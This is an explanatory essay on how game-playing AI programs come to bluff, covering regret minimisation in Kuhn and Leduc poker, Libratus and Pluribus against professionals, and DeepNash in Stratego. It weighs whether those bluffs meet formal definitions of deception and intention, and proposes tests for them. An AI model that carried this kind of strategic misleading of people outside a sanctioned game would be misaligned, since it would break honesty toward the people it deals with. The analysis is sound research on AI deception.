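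In poker, a player makes several decisions in sequence without seeing the opponent's cards. CFR keeps a separate table of regrets for each combination of the player's own card and the bets so far. Kuhn poker has twelve such combinations. CFR weights each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions would lead to that situation. It leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier actions, as if the player had deliberately played to get there, which is why the regrets are called counterfactual.

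The first two iterations in Kuhn poker show how a bluff arises. Suppose the first player holds a 1, the worst card. In the first iteration neither player has any regrets, so both choose every action at random.

1. If he bets, the opponent folds half the time, for a gain of 1, and calls half the time, for a loss of 2. The average is −0.5.
2. If he passes, the opponent passes half the time, and he loses 1. The other half of the time the opponent bets, and he loses 1 by folding or 2 by calling, each equally often. The average is −1.25.
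3. His random choice between betting and passing earns −0.875 on average. His regret is therefore +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing, so in the second iteration he bets his 1 every time.

By then the opponent has also changed and calls with both a 2 and a 3, so the bluff loses 2 every time. Passing would have lost only 1, since the first player has learned to fold a 1 when the opponent bets. The regret for passing therefore rises by 1 to 0.625, while the regret for betting stays at 0.375. In the third iteration he bets his 1 with probability 0.375.

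The policies change a lot from one iteration to the next, so the program also averages all the policies it has used. Neller and Lanctot stress that this average approaches equilibrium in a two-player game of this kind, but the final policy does not necessarily do so. After three iterations, the average chance of betting with a 1 is still 0.625, nearly twice the highest rate in Kuhn's solution.

*CFR and Poker*, a textbook chapter, gives the averages after 5,000 iterations, using a jack, queen and king for Kuhn's 1, 2 and 3. The first player bets a jack with probability 0.215 and a king with probability 0.668, close to Kuhn's ratio of one to three. The second player bets a jack after a pass with probability 0.343, close to Kuhn's one-third. The chapter compares the 0.215 with an "NE" (equilibrium) value of 0.333, but that is only one end of Kuhn's range, and the program settled near another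 point within it. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) found that simple versions of CFR, applied to von Neumann's poker, return one of many possible equilibria at random. How often such a program bluffs can therefore depend partly on the particular run.

The bluff appears only as a number in these tables. Neller and Lanctot's code for Kuhn poker has two actions, PASS and BET, and pays out chips according to who folded and who had the higher card. It has no rule for weak cards and no variable for the opponent's beliefs. Tuomas Sandholm, Libratus's co-creator, told Communications of the ACM that bluffing is "a mathematical phenomenon" that emerges from the algorithms. According to the same article, the most successful programs for no-limit poker do not explicitly model their opponents.

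### Two programs learn Leduc Hold'em

CFR works through the rules of a game systematically, so one might expect it to find an optimal bluff, but programs that learn only from the results of their own play can bluff too. Hurwitz and Marwala (2007), in *Learning to Bluff*, trained neural networks to play Lerpa, a card game in which a player who stays in and wins no tricks has to pay. At first, one network stopped playing altogether because it was losing chips, so the researchers made it play its first 200 hands. They report that their networks eventually learned, unprompted, to bluff and to call each other's bluffs.

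*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) compared the two approaches directly. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the future reward from each available action. Leduc Hold'em is a small poker game with one private card per player, one public card, and two rounds of betting, one before the public card appears and one after. It normally uses six cards, but the researchers used all 52.

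A DQN and a CFR program trained against each other for 100,000 games, then played another 100,000 for evaluation. Whenever the CFR program updated its policy, it treated the DQN's current policy as fixed, which differs from ordinary self-play. The CFR program won between 50% and 54% of games for most of the training. The researchers acknowledge that the training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play.

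They counted bluffs in two ways. Under the threshold definition, a bluff is any raise with no pair and a private card below a ten. Under the statistical definition, the player must have a weaker hand than an observer would expect from the raise, and the raise must be worth more than checking or calling. Under both definitions, a bluff succeeds if the opponent folds.

| Program | Success rate, threshold definition | Success rate, statistical definition |
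|---|---|---|
| CFR | 36% | 37% |
| DQN | 34% | 39% |

The CFR program attempted more bluffs than the DQN under both definitions. Both programs usually called suspected bluffs before the public card appeared and folded to them afterwards. Začiragić and colleagues conclude that bluffing results more from the game than from the algorithm. This agrees with the arithmetic of the smaller games, but the experiment is limited evidence because each program learned when to fold by playing against the other.

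The threshold definition is also a crude way to detect a bluff. Before the public card appears, nobody has a pair, and a nine beats more than half of the cards the opponent could hold. A raise with a nine counts as a bluff, even though it may be an ordinary bet on a fairly good hand. This matters because the CFR program's supposed bluffs were most common with sevens, eights and nines. The definition also misses a player who raises with an unpaired king to pretend to have a pair.

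That raise can count as a bluff under the statistical definition, which is closer to what people mean by the word. But calculating an observer's beliefs would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used the hands with which players had raised in similar situations. A pair counted as misrepresented if it was more than half a standard deviation weaker than the average pair among those hands. If players had pairs in more than 70% of the raises, every raise without a pair counted as misrepresentation. The researchers also replaced expected values with payoffs, which depend partly on luck.

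These methods can detect raises with unusually weak hands, but they can't show what the opponent believed. A fold counts as a success even if the opponent's hand was worse. A success rate of 36% also doesn't show whether the bluffs were profitable. A pot-sized bluff with a hopeless hand has to work half the time to break even, but raises in Leduc have fixed sizes, and a weak card can still win by pairing the public card.

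### Whether a well-informed opponent is deceived

An opponent who knows the equilibrium policy for a pot-sized bet will give each such bet a one-in-three chance of being a bluff. About 100 out of 300 such bets will be bluffs, so his probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. The earlier objection that a player at equilibrium has no false belief relies on this calibration.

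The betting even gives the opponent information. If the bettor has a winning hand one time in four, the opponent's estimate of that chance rises from 25% to 67% after a bet and falls to zero after a check. These changes make the estimate more accurate on average, but a bluff makes it less accurate by raising it to 67% when the hand is a loser. In the war game described earlier, by contrast, the weak defender's bluff left the attacker's estimate unchanged.

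Like the attacker in that game, the opponent still makes mistakes in individual hands. He folds to half of the bluffs and loses a pot of 100 chips each time. On average he loses 37.5 chips per hand, compared with 25 against a bettor he knew never bluffed.

The policy therefore counts as behavioural deception if the opponent's "belief" means whatever he acts on in a particular hand, but not if it means his estimate of the odds. Park and colleagues' definition does not specify which meaning applies.

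Ward and his co-authors' formal test of intentional deception gives stranger results. The test infers beliefs from actions, so by its standard an opponent who folds to a bluff believes that the bettor has a winning hand, and one who calls believes that he does not. Yet the same opponent folds half the time and calls half the time, with the same estimate of the odds. If we apply the test to his whole policy instead of a single action, he has neither belief, because he would always fold if he knew the bettor had a winning hand and always call if he knew the bet was a bluff.

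The test for intention is also hard to apply at exact equilibrium. In the war game, the bluffing policy earned more than the honest one because it prevented an attack. In the poker game, if the opponent keeps calling half the time, the bettor averages 37.5 chips whether he bluffs or not. Since bluffing earns him nothing extra, the test implies that he does not intend to make the opponent fold.

This seems to be a weakness of the test, since a tiny mistake by the opponent reverses the answer. If he folds 51% of the time instead of 50%, each bluff earns 2 chips on average, and the bettor now intends the fold, though his policy has not changed. The answer also changes if the opponent can adapt. If the bettor stopped bluffing, the opponent would learn to stop calling, and the bettor's average would fall to 25. Over many hands, then, the purpose of his bluffs is to keep the opponent calling when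 the bettor has the winning hand.

Real opponents do not play exactly at equilibrium. In *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game* (1997), thirty pairs of people played three simple poker games. Players with hidden information bluffed less often than they would at equilibrium, and their opponents called more often. Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, found that experienced online players started closer to equilibrium than novices did, but that individuals in both groups varied too much to fit equilibrium play.

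This weakens the calibration argument but does not show that people are generally too trusting. People who call too often behave as if they suspect too many bluffs, though some may simply want to see the cards. Against an opponent who calls 60% of pot-sized bets, each bluff loses 20 chips on average, and never bluffing would earn more than the equilibrium policy. A program that learned from such opponents would be rewarded for bluffing less. The equilibrium program would mislead players who fold too often, and a program that adapted to those players would bluff more.

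The calibration argument also assumes that the opponent knows the program's policy, but a person playing a new program doesn't. He can learn how often it bluffs only from the hands he sees, and a player who folds usually doesn't see the bettor's cards. If he calls a bet of 10,000 chips only 1% of the time, as he would in equilibrium, he will see the program's cards about once in every hundred such bets.

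## Libratus and Pluribus against poker professionals

Real poker is far too large for the tables of regrets that solve Kuhn's three-card game. In no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form, each player receives two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one, and they can bet any amount up to all their chips. With two players and $20,000 each, the game has so many decision points that no computer could visit each one even once. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built two programs that beat professionals at no-limit hold'em. Libratus played one opponent at a time in 2017, and Pluribus played at tables of six in 2019.

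### How Libratus chose its bets

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes three parts of Libratus ("heads-up" means between two players). The first part computed a policy, called the "blueprint", in advance for a simplified version of the game. The simplified game treats a bet of $101 like a bet of $100, and in the later rounds it groups similar hands, which reduces 2.4 billion combinations of cards in the last round to 1.25 million groups. It has about 10^12 decision points, according to Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus*, a shorter description of the system. Libratus computed the blueprint by playing the simplified game against itself, without data from human play. It used a form of counterfactual regret minimization that samples hands and usually skips actions that have done very badly so far.

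The blueprint was detailed enough for the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, Libratus used it only to estimate what each hand was worth, and solved the rest of the game again during play. If an opponent bet $150 when the simplified game included only bets of $100 and $200, earlier programs rounded the bet to one of those sizes. Libratus instead added the $150 bet to its model of the rest of the hand and computed a response.

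Solving part of a poker hand separately is risky, because the best play there depends on what the program would have done elsewhere. If the solver assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, an opponent who plays differently may be able to exploit the result. Libratus's solver therefore gave an imaginary opponent a choice, for each hand she might hold, between playing on against the new policy and taking a payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of the hand's value. The solver then looked for a policy that gave her as little reason as possible to play on.

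Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit in a small test game. A worst-case opponent could gain 146.5 big blinds per 100 hands against a program that rounded unfamiliar bets, but only 11.9 against one that used the new method. (A big blind is a compulsory bet that one player makes before seeing any cards.)

Overnight, the third part of Libratus picked three bet sizes that the professionals had often used in the first round and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It computed responses to them and added those ready by morning. The records of play could also have shown which professionals folded too often, but Brown and Sandholm mostly avoided using them for this, because a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit someone becomes exploitable itself. As a partial exception, some of the overnight responses assumed that the opponent would always use the newly added bet size, and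 Libratus used these only against opponents who did so most of the time.

Much of Libratus's strength seems to have come from solving during play. Its blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, by 0.8 big blinds per 100 hands (margin of error 1.5). When it also solved during play, Libratus won by 6.3 (margin of error 2.8).

### Twenty days against four professionals

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game. They shared $200,000, of which $120,000 depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four. Libratus beat each of them individually and won overall by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (given in the paper as 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand). Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 4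 big blinds per 100 hands. The p-value calculation treats the hands as independent, though both sides adapted during the match. Still, a win this large over so many hands leaves little doubt that Libratus was stronger.

The professionals could apparently study even the hands that Libratus did not show at the table. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, quotes a 2023 interview in which Brown recalled that at the end of each day the organisers gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held. Normally, he said, a player sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The main text of the Science paper does not mention the logs, and a second source would be useful because the story makes the victory more impressive. But all four professionals would have known about the logs and could have disputed a false account.

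If he is right, the professionals could study the policy itself. They played about 6,000 hands a day between them. If Libratus made very large bets in one hand out of a hundred (an invented figure), ten days of logs would show about 600 such bets and the cards behind them, enough to estimate the share of bluffs to within about four percentage points. The professionals could not learn the whole policy from the logs, because most situations never came up, and Libratus varied its bet sizes at random by up to 8% and changed a little overnight. But in common situations, the main thing they could not know was which cards Libratus held in the current hand.

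The professionals lost despite having the logs, which isn't surprising, since knowing how often an equilibrium policy bluffs does not reveal which bets are bluffs. They could have understood how Libratus played and still lost through errors in their own betting, calling and folding.

### Bets many times the size of the pot

Poker players call a bet larger than the pot an overbet. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown said that people usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, and perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. A professional with the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes deciding whether to call. Strong players had mostly avoided overbets, which they associated with bad players who go all-in for no reason. According to Brown, the professionals left the match saying that they would overbet more,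 and overbetting has since become much more common in high-stakes games.

Brown does not say how many of these bets Libratus made or how many were bluffs. He says they worked because Libratus made them with the right balance of hands, which fits the earlier calculation that almost half of such enormous bets can be bluffs. Brown took the professionals' discomfort as a sign that the program was playing well, but it had no effect on how Libratus chose its bets.

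Brown and Sandholm chose most of the bet sizes, including multiples of the pot, from those that earlier leading programs commonly used, and an algorithm selected some of the early ones. Self-play and solving then determined how often to use each size and with which cards.

### Pluribus and the six-player game

The guarantee that makes equilibrium useful in two-player poker does not hold for six players. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate one reason with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. In every equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly. If each player computes a different equilibrium and takes their place in it, the players will probably end up unevenly spaced. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore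 aimed to build a program that beat strong human players in practice, rather than one that played an equilibrium.

Pluribus used no human data and started by playing at random against copies of itself. It computed its blueprint strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core hours. Renting that computing time would have cost about $144. Libratus had used about 25 million core hours, including 13 million for experiments and evaluation and 6 million for its initial strategy. Pluribus needed only two processors during play.

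Late in a hand, Libratus solved each situation through to the end. With more players this quickly requires too much computation, so early in a hand Pluribus looked only part of the way ahead. Looking a few moves ahead works well in chess but can fail badly when players hide information. For example, a program choosing rock, paper or scissors in secret might assume that its opponent will then choose each with equal probability. All three choices look equally good under that assumption, so the program may settle on rock every time and lose as soon as the opponent switches to paper.

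Pluribus avoided this by letting the players in its search switch strategies at the point where the look-ahead stopped. Each could continue with the blueprint or with a version more inclined to fold, to call or to raise. A policy that bluffed too often would do badly against players who switched to calling more, so the search would move away from it. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Brown, Sandholm and Amos, had introduced this idea for two players and let only the opponent switch. According to *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), that made the program rather defensive, so Pluribus let every player switch, including itself.

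Pluribus also had to keep its bets from revealing its cards. Before acting, it computed what it would do with every hand it could hold, balancing its play across strong and weak hands, and then took the action computed for its real hand.

Pluribus kept a probability for each of the 1,326 pairs of private cards that each player, including itself, might hold, from the viewpoint of an outsider who saw only the bets and the shared cards. All pairs started out equally likely. If its policy was to bet 80% of the time with a pair of kings and 20% of the time with an ace and a two, then after a bet, any particular pair of kings would be four times as likely as any particular ace and two. Pluribus updated the probabilities for its opponents in the same way, as if they followed the strategy it had computed for them.

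### How strong the evidence for Pluribus is

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. Each had won at least $1 million at poker, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. The professionals played under aliases, but the organisers did not disguise which player was Pluribus.

In another experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. The copies did not know who their opponents were and could not deliberately team up against the human. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at six-player hold'em, also played 5,000 hands, after Brown and Sandholm had submitted the final version of their paper. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, reports his result.

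| Match | Hands | Program's winnings, big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 | about 4 |
| One Pluribus with five professionals | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Elias | 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Ferguson | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Loeliger | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

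The Pluribus figures are estimates adjusted for luck, and can differ from the number of chips won or lost. The adjustment subtracts the estimated effect of good or bad cards and accounts for Pluribus's random choices. Facebook AI estimates that this reduces the number of hands needed for a reliable result by a factor of about ten.

Even so, the main result for Pluribus is less certain than the one for Libratus. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning. A two-sided test, which would also allow for it losing, would give about 0.056 and miss the usual 5% threshold. Including the 13 hands the professionals played beyond the planned 10,000 would raise the estimated win rate from 4.8 to 5.1, which shows how much a few hands can matter. The extra hands may also explain why Facebook AI gives a p-value of 0.021.

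Playing against copies of Pluribus, Elias and Ferguson together lost 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5, although Ferguson's loss alone was not statistically significant. Loeliger's result is consistent with an even match. It seems clear that Pluribus could compete with the best players and beat most of them, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved, told Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that it had not been clear beforehand whether the two-player techniques would reach the highest professional level. He called the result "certainly a notable milestone".

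### A bluff against Linus Loeliger

Hernandez's Wall Street Journal report *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (2019) describes one hand card by card. Pluribus held the ace and two of clubs and raised to $250. Two professionals called, bringing the pot to $800.

1. The first three shared cards were the jack of spades, the five of diamonds and the king of clubs, which did not help Pluribus. It bet $800. One player folded and Loeliger called.
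2. The next card was the three of hearts. Pluribus bet $2,400, and Loeliger called again.
3. The last card was the eight of spades. Pluribus had nothing better than a high ace, and bet its remaining $6,550. Loeliger folded a king and a ten, which gave him a pair of kings and would have won.

The $2,400 bet was only partly a bluff, because Pluribus still had about one chance in six of drawing a four, for a straight, or an ace, for a higher pair than Loeliger's. By the last bet there were no more cards to come, and Pluribus could realistically win only if he folded. The pot was then $7,200, so a $6,550 bet that always lost when called would break even if he folded about 48% of the time.

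Loeliger needed about a 32% chance of winning to justify a call. He could have thought there was a 30% chance that Pluribus was bluffing and still have been right to fold. His fold therefore doesn't show that he believed Pluribus had the better hand, and Hernandez could not reach him for comment. The bluff clearly worked, but the evidence that it produced a false belief is weaker. The fold does meet a behavioural test of belief, because Loeliger acted as he would have if he had known he was beaten.

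The blueprint's limited choice of bet sizes also helps explain the size of the last two bets. For the first raise in each of the last two rounds, it included at most three sizes: half the pot, the whole pot, and everything the player had left. The developers had chosen such sizes by hand, after seeing which ones earlier versions of Pluribus preferred. As with Libratus, the computation determined when to use them.

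### What the programs represented

Both programs calculated with ranges, meaning the hands a player might hold and the probability of each. When Libratus solved the rest of a hand, it used its earlier policy to work out its own range. When it first reached the third round, it also assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint, but after that it used the more cautious method. Pluribus explicitly tracked the ranges of all players, including the range its own bets implied.

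This comes close to representing a belief about Pluribus, but it is the belief of an ideal observer who knows the program's policy. Pluribus had no record of what Loeliger thought, how confident he was or whether he tended to fold under pressure. Brown and Sandholm state that it played a fixed strategy and did not adapt to its opponents' observed tendencies. The organisers also told Elias and Ferguson that it would not react to how long they took to decide. Michael Gagliano, one of the professionals, told Hernandez that a big part of poker is exploiting an opponent's lack of stamina, and that "the algorithm is not doing that."

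The case for attributing intentions to a program is stronger if it recomputes its policy during play, but for Pluribus that case is limited. Pluribus would recompute its bets if the shared cards or the bet sizes changed, but not if a different person sat down. If someone who never folds had taken Loeliger's seat and made the same bets, Pluribus would have bluffed him just as often and lost money on average with each hopeless bluff.

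It is therefore hard to say that Pluribus intended to make Loeliger in particular fold, but easier to say that it intended to make the opponent in its model fold. If the developers changed the model so that this opponent always folded, the search could find a different policy that did at least as well, which is roughly what Ward and his co-authors require for intention. Outsiders can't easily test this because Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode but withheld the code, on the grounds that people play poker commercially.

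Pluribus also falls short of strategic deception. In its search, a bluff earns chips because the modelled opponent cannot tell the weak hand from the strong ones and has to respond to all of them in the same way. The calculation uses the opponent's ignorance but does not depend on whether he forms a false belief.

### Mathematics or learned deception

The developers have consistently described bluffing as a result of calculation. Brown told Hernandez that people think of it as a human ability that involves looking into another person's eyes, but that "It's really about math". Communications of the ACM quoted a similar view from Sandholm, yet it also explains that winning more money requires deception about the strength of one's hidden cards. Sandholm also told Hernandez that a poker player has to consider whether an adversary "is trying to deceive you".

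A Wall Street Journal article presented Pluribus as a master of deception. The bluff it describes took a large pot from one player, but its subheading claims that Pluribus "wiped out five human poker players with one lousy hand". The evidence for the program's strength comes from thousands of hands. Pluribus learned to bet with weak cards by adjusting regrets during training, as already seen in Kuhn poker, but the article describes a "digital brain" that realised it could win this way.

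Surveys of AI behaviour tend to agree with the press. Park and colleagues count Pluribus's bluffing as learned deception. Dharna and colleagues go further, concluding from Libratus that a strong AI system will exploit patterns in human expectations as readily as patterns in the game, and that learning poker required Libratus to model other players, at least implicitly. These conclusions are hard to reconcile with how Libratus worked. It learned its strategy by playing against itself, and its developers deliberately avoided exploiting the habits of particular people. If professionals misjudged its overbets because they expected only bad players to make them, Libratus benefited from that expectation without having any information about it.

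I think the developers are right about how the bluffs arise, and that their explanation is a good reason to reject claims that the programs read their opponents. But whether the bluffs deceive anyone also depends on how they affect the human opponent.

Dharna and colleagues also make a factual error when they call Libratus "neural-network-based". Its main parts were a blueprint computed by regret minimization, a solver that ran during play, and the overnight repairs. DeepStack, a poker program other researchers developed at about the same time, did use a neural network to estimate the value of situations early in a hand, and Brown and Sandholm discuss this difference. The error matters here because it can be very difficult to find out what a neural network represents, whereas Libratus's developers described the quantities it computed and what they stood for.

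Libratus played heads-up, but all of the Pluribus matches reported here had six players. The two-player guarantee does not cover six-player games, so the evidence that Pluribus bluffed well comes from its results against professionals.

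## Bluffing with hidden pieces in Stratego

Stratego has two players, so a player who follows an equilibrium policy is again guaranteed not to lose on average. Bluffs are harder to recognise in Stratego than in poker. A large bet on a worthless hand has little purpose except to make somebody fold, but a piece that moves towards an enemy piece may be attacking, exploring, blocking or bluffing.

Each player arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest them on a ten-by-ten board. The opponent can see where the pieces stand but not what they are. The players then take turns moving one piece, usually by one square. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces. The lower-ranked one leaves the board, or both do if they are equal. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving the opponent with no legal move.

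Three pieces matter most for the bluffs described below:

- The 10, or Marshal, is the highest piece. Each player has one.
- The Spy loses almost every battle, but it captures the 10 if it is the one that attacks.
- The Scout ranks only 2, and each player has eight. It can cross several empty squares in one move, but this shows the opponent that it is a Scout. A bluffing Scout therefore has to walk one square at a time.

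*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, a Stratego program from the AI company DeepMind. The paper distinguishes positive bluffing, in which a player moves a piece as if it ranked higher than it does, from negative bluffing, in which the player moves it as if it ranked lower.

### Why looking ahead is harder than in poker

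Pluribus could keep a probability for each of the 1,326 pairs of cards a player might hold. In Stratego, one player's pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a later program called Ataraxos. No computer can list that many arrangements, let alone update a probability for each after every move. (Perolat and colleagues give 10^66 for each player, but judging by the arithmetic, that figure seems to count both players' arrangements together.)

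Stratego games are also long, often lasting hundreds of moves, and a program can't split them into small parts and solve each separately, as it can with the last rounds of a poker hand. Fan and Farina (2026) give similar reasons in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* for why counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind the poker programs, struggles with Stratego.

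### How DeepNash learned

DeepMind's researchers therefore trained a neural network to choose moves directly, without searching ahead. The network receives DeepNash's own pieces, the last 40 moves, and what each side can work out about the other's pieces from the rules. It produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. It learned to arrange and move its pieces by playing about 5.5 billion games against itself, without any human games.

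Ordinary self-play may cycle through strategies instead of settling at an equilibrium. The poker programs' method averages all the past policies, which takes a lot of memory or introduces errors when each policy is a large neural network.

DeepNash's training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, changes the reward instead. It compares each player's policy with a fixed reference policy:

adjusted reward = reward − η ln(p / p_ref) + η ln(o / o_ref)

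Here p is the player's probability of choosing its action, and p_ref is the probability under the reference policy. The opponent's corresponding probabilities are o and o_ref. DeepNash's developers set η, the strength of the adjustment, to 0.2. A player that chooses an action twice as often as the reference policy does therefore loses about 0.14, and its opponent gains the same amount. This discourages the large policy changes that keep learners cycling between strategies.

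Training repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the reward using the current reference policy.
2. Train until the policies stop changing much.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The matching player wins if the coins are the same, and the other wins if they differ, so at equilibrium both show heads half the time. The first reference policy shows heads 99.9% of the time. After one round, the matching player shows heads 89.6% of the time and the other player 26.3%. Applying the same formula again gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives 48% and 50%. As the policies approach equilibrium, they differ less from the reference, so the adjustment shrinks.

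Mathematicians can prove that the method reaches equilibrium in small games. In Stratego, measuring how far DeepNash is from equilibrium would require finding the best possible reply to it, which takes too much computation. The claim that DeepNash plays close to equilibrium is therefore based mainly on its results.

During a match, DeepNash discards moves that its network gives a probability below 3%, then chooses at random from the rest using the network's probabilities. Its developers also added a check that looks two steps ahead for obvious blunders. The check affected fewer than 1.5% of its turns in the matches against people.

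### How well DeepNash played

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it also won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on Gravon, a website for board games. This put it third in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings.

Sokota and colleagues argue that the Gravon result makes DeepNash look stronger than it was. Most strong players had left the site by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents did not know that they were facing a program, or that they could safely exploit the same weakness repeatedly because its strategy was fixed. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. The losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues had built a rival program, but the championship record supports their view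 and shows that DeepNash was a strong player but not the best.

The bluffs all come from matches on Gravon, where DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing an AI. They presumably read its moves as they would have read a person's.

### Three bluffs on Gravon

In one match, DeepNash used a Scout to chase an 8 that its opponent had already revealed. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, a 2022 post on DeepMind's website by Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, adds that DeepNash had already lost its only 9. Only its 10 could therefore capture the 8 and survive. The opponent decided that the pursuer was probably the 10, led it next to their Spy, and attacked with the Spy, which lost to the Scout. This left the opponent without the only piece that could attack DeepNash's 10 and survive, while DeepNash had risked one of its least valuable pieces.

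This was a positive bluff, and the chase seems to have caused the mistake. A player starts with 33 movable pieces, including eight Scouts and one 10. If all we know about a piece is that it has moved, it is eight times as likely to be a Scout as the 10.

In another match, DeepNash moved its hidden 10 towards the opponent's 10. The opponent thought it was a weaker piece, perhaps a Spy on its way to attack, tried to capture it with a known 8, and lost the 8. Perolat and colleagues call this negative bluffing, but they also write that the opponent took the advance for a positive bluff, in which a weak piece acts strong. If so, the move would be less like a bluff than like a bet with a winning hand, because DeepNash moved a strong piece the way strong pieces usually move and the opponent was too suspicious.

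In the last example, DeepNash moved a hidden Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player might do with a Spy. A few moves later, DeepNash's 7 captured a 5 that could otherwise have taken the Scout and exposed it. Perolat and colleagues write that the Scout could "easily" be interpreted as a Spy, but they do not say that the opponent made this mistake. The loss of the 5 does not show that it did, because a 5 beats both a Scout and a Spy, so the opponent would have had reason to attack either piece with it.

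### What these positions can show

Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer might. They then write that DeepNash was "pretending" the Scout was the 10. They appear to have inferred what the opponents believed from the opponents' moves.

The positions in the paper were chosen as illustrations. The paper does not report how often DeepNash chased an 8 with a Scout or how often the Scout was captured. DeepNash chooses many of its moves at random, so 50 long games will contain some odd moves that happen to work.

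Still, a program this strong probably makes real bluffs. If only the 10 ever chased an 8, every chase would reveal the 10 and the opponent could prepare the Spy. Occasionally chasing with a Scout makes the 10 safer, much as bluffs in poker help strong hands.

DeepNash also learned to keep information from its opponent. In one match, it had lost a 7 and an 8 while its opponent still had every piece ranked 7 or above. The network nevertheless estimated DeepNash's chance of winning at about 70%, because DeepNash had located the opponent's best pieces and kept its own hidden, and it went on to win. In another position, it assigned zero probability to capturing a 6 with its hidden 9, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. Hiding a piece keeps the opponent ignorant but, unlike a bluff, does not lead them to a wrong conclusion.

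DeepNash has no separate model of what the opponent believes. The closest thing it has is an input describing what the opponent can deduce about DeepNash's pieces. This input is calculated from the rules alone and leaves out what a piece's behaviour suggests, so after a Scout chases an 8, the input does not show the Scout as any more likely to be the 10. The network may have learned how a chase looks to an opponent, but Perolat and colleagues do not report examining the network for this.

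### Testing whether the Scout was meant to mislead

For the Scout that chased the 8, the outcome to guarantee in Ward and his co-authors' test for intention is that the opponent treats it as the 10 and brings out the Spy. Two changes to the game would help show whether DeepNash chose the chase for this effect:

- **Make the mistake impossible.** Keep the Scout hidden, but reveal DeepNash's 10 somewhere else on the board. The opponent can no longer mistake the Scout for the 10. If the chase depended on that mistake, DeepNash should now chase less often.
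- **Make the response certain.** Change the opponent so that the Spy comes out and attacks the Scout whether or not the Scout chases the 8. If DeepNash chased only to draw out the Spy, some quieter policy should now do at least as well. If chasing is still better, it must have had another purpose, such as driving the 8 away.

Revealing the Scout itself would be a poorer test. A revealed Scout is easy to capture, so DeepNash might stop chasing simply because the Scout had lost the protection of being hidden.

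Researchers could test the first change without playing any games, by comparing the network's probabilities before and after revealing the 10. They would need many positions, chosen without regard to whether the bluff worked. They should also reveal a different piece, such as a 7, in the same positions, to check that any shift in the probabilities does not come just from having one more piece exposed. The second change is harder to test because the network has no input that describes how a particular opponent will respond, so researchers would have to retrain it in the altered game.

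Perolat and colleagues do not report either test, but one of their adjustments gives a hint. Suppose one of DeepNash's hidden pieces stood next to the opponent's known 10 and did not attack. A careful opponent would conclude that the piece was not the Spy, but the network's input did not include this conclusion. The developers added a rule to correct the input in such cases, and saw that DeepNash then avoided some kinds of "inconsistent bluffing". Its bluffs therefore seem to depend partly on the information in its input about what the opponent can know. However, this observation was informal, and DeepNash with the rule did not do significantly better against a version without it.

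Running the full test on DeepNash may no longer be possible. When Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between DeepNash and their own program, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

### Ataraxos and the world champion

Ataraxos, the program built by Sokota and colleagues, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, the match took place in July 2025 and the paper appeared in Nature on 1 October 2026.

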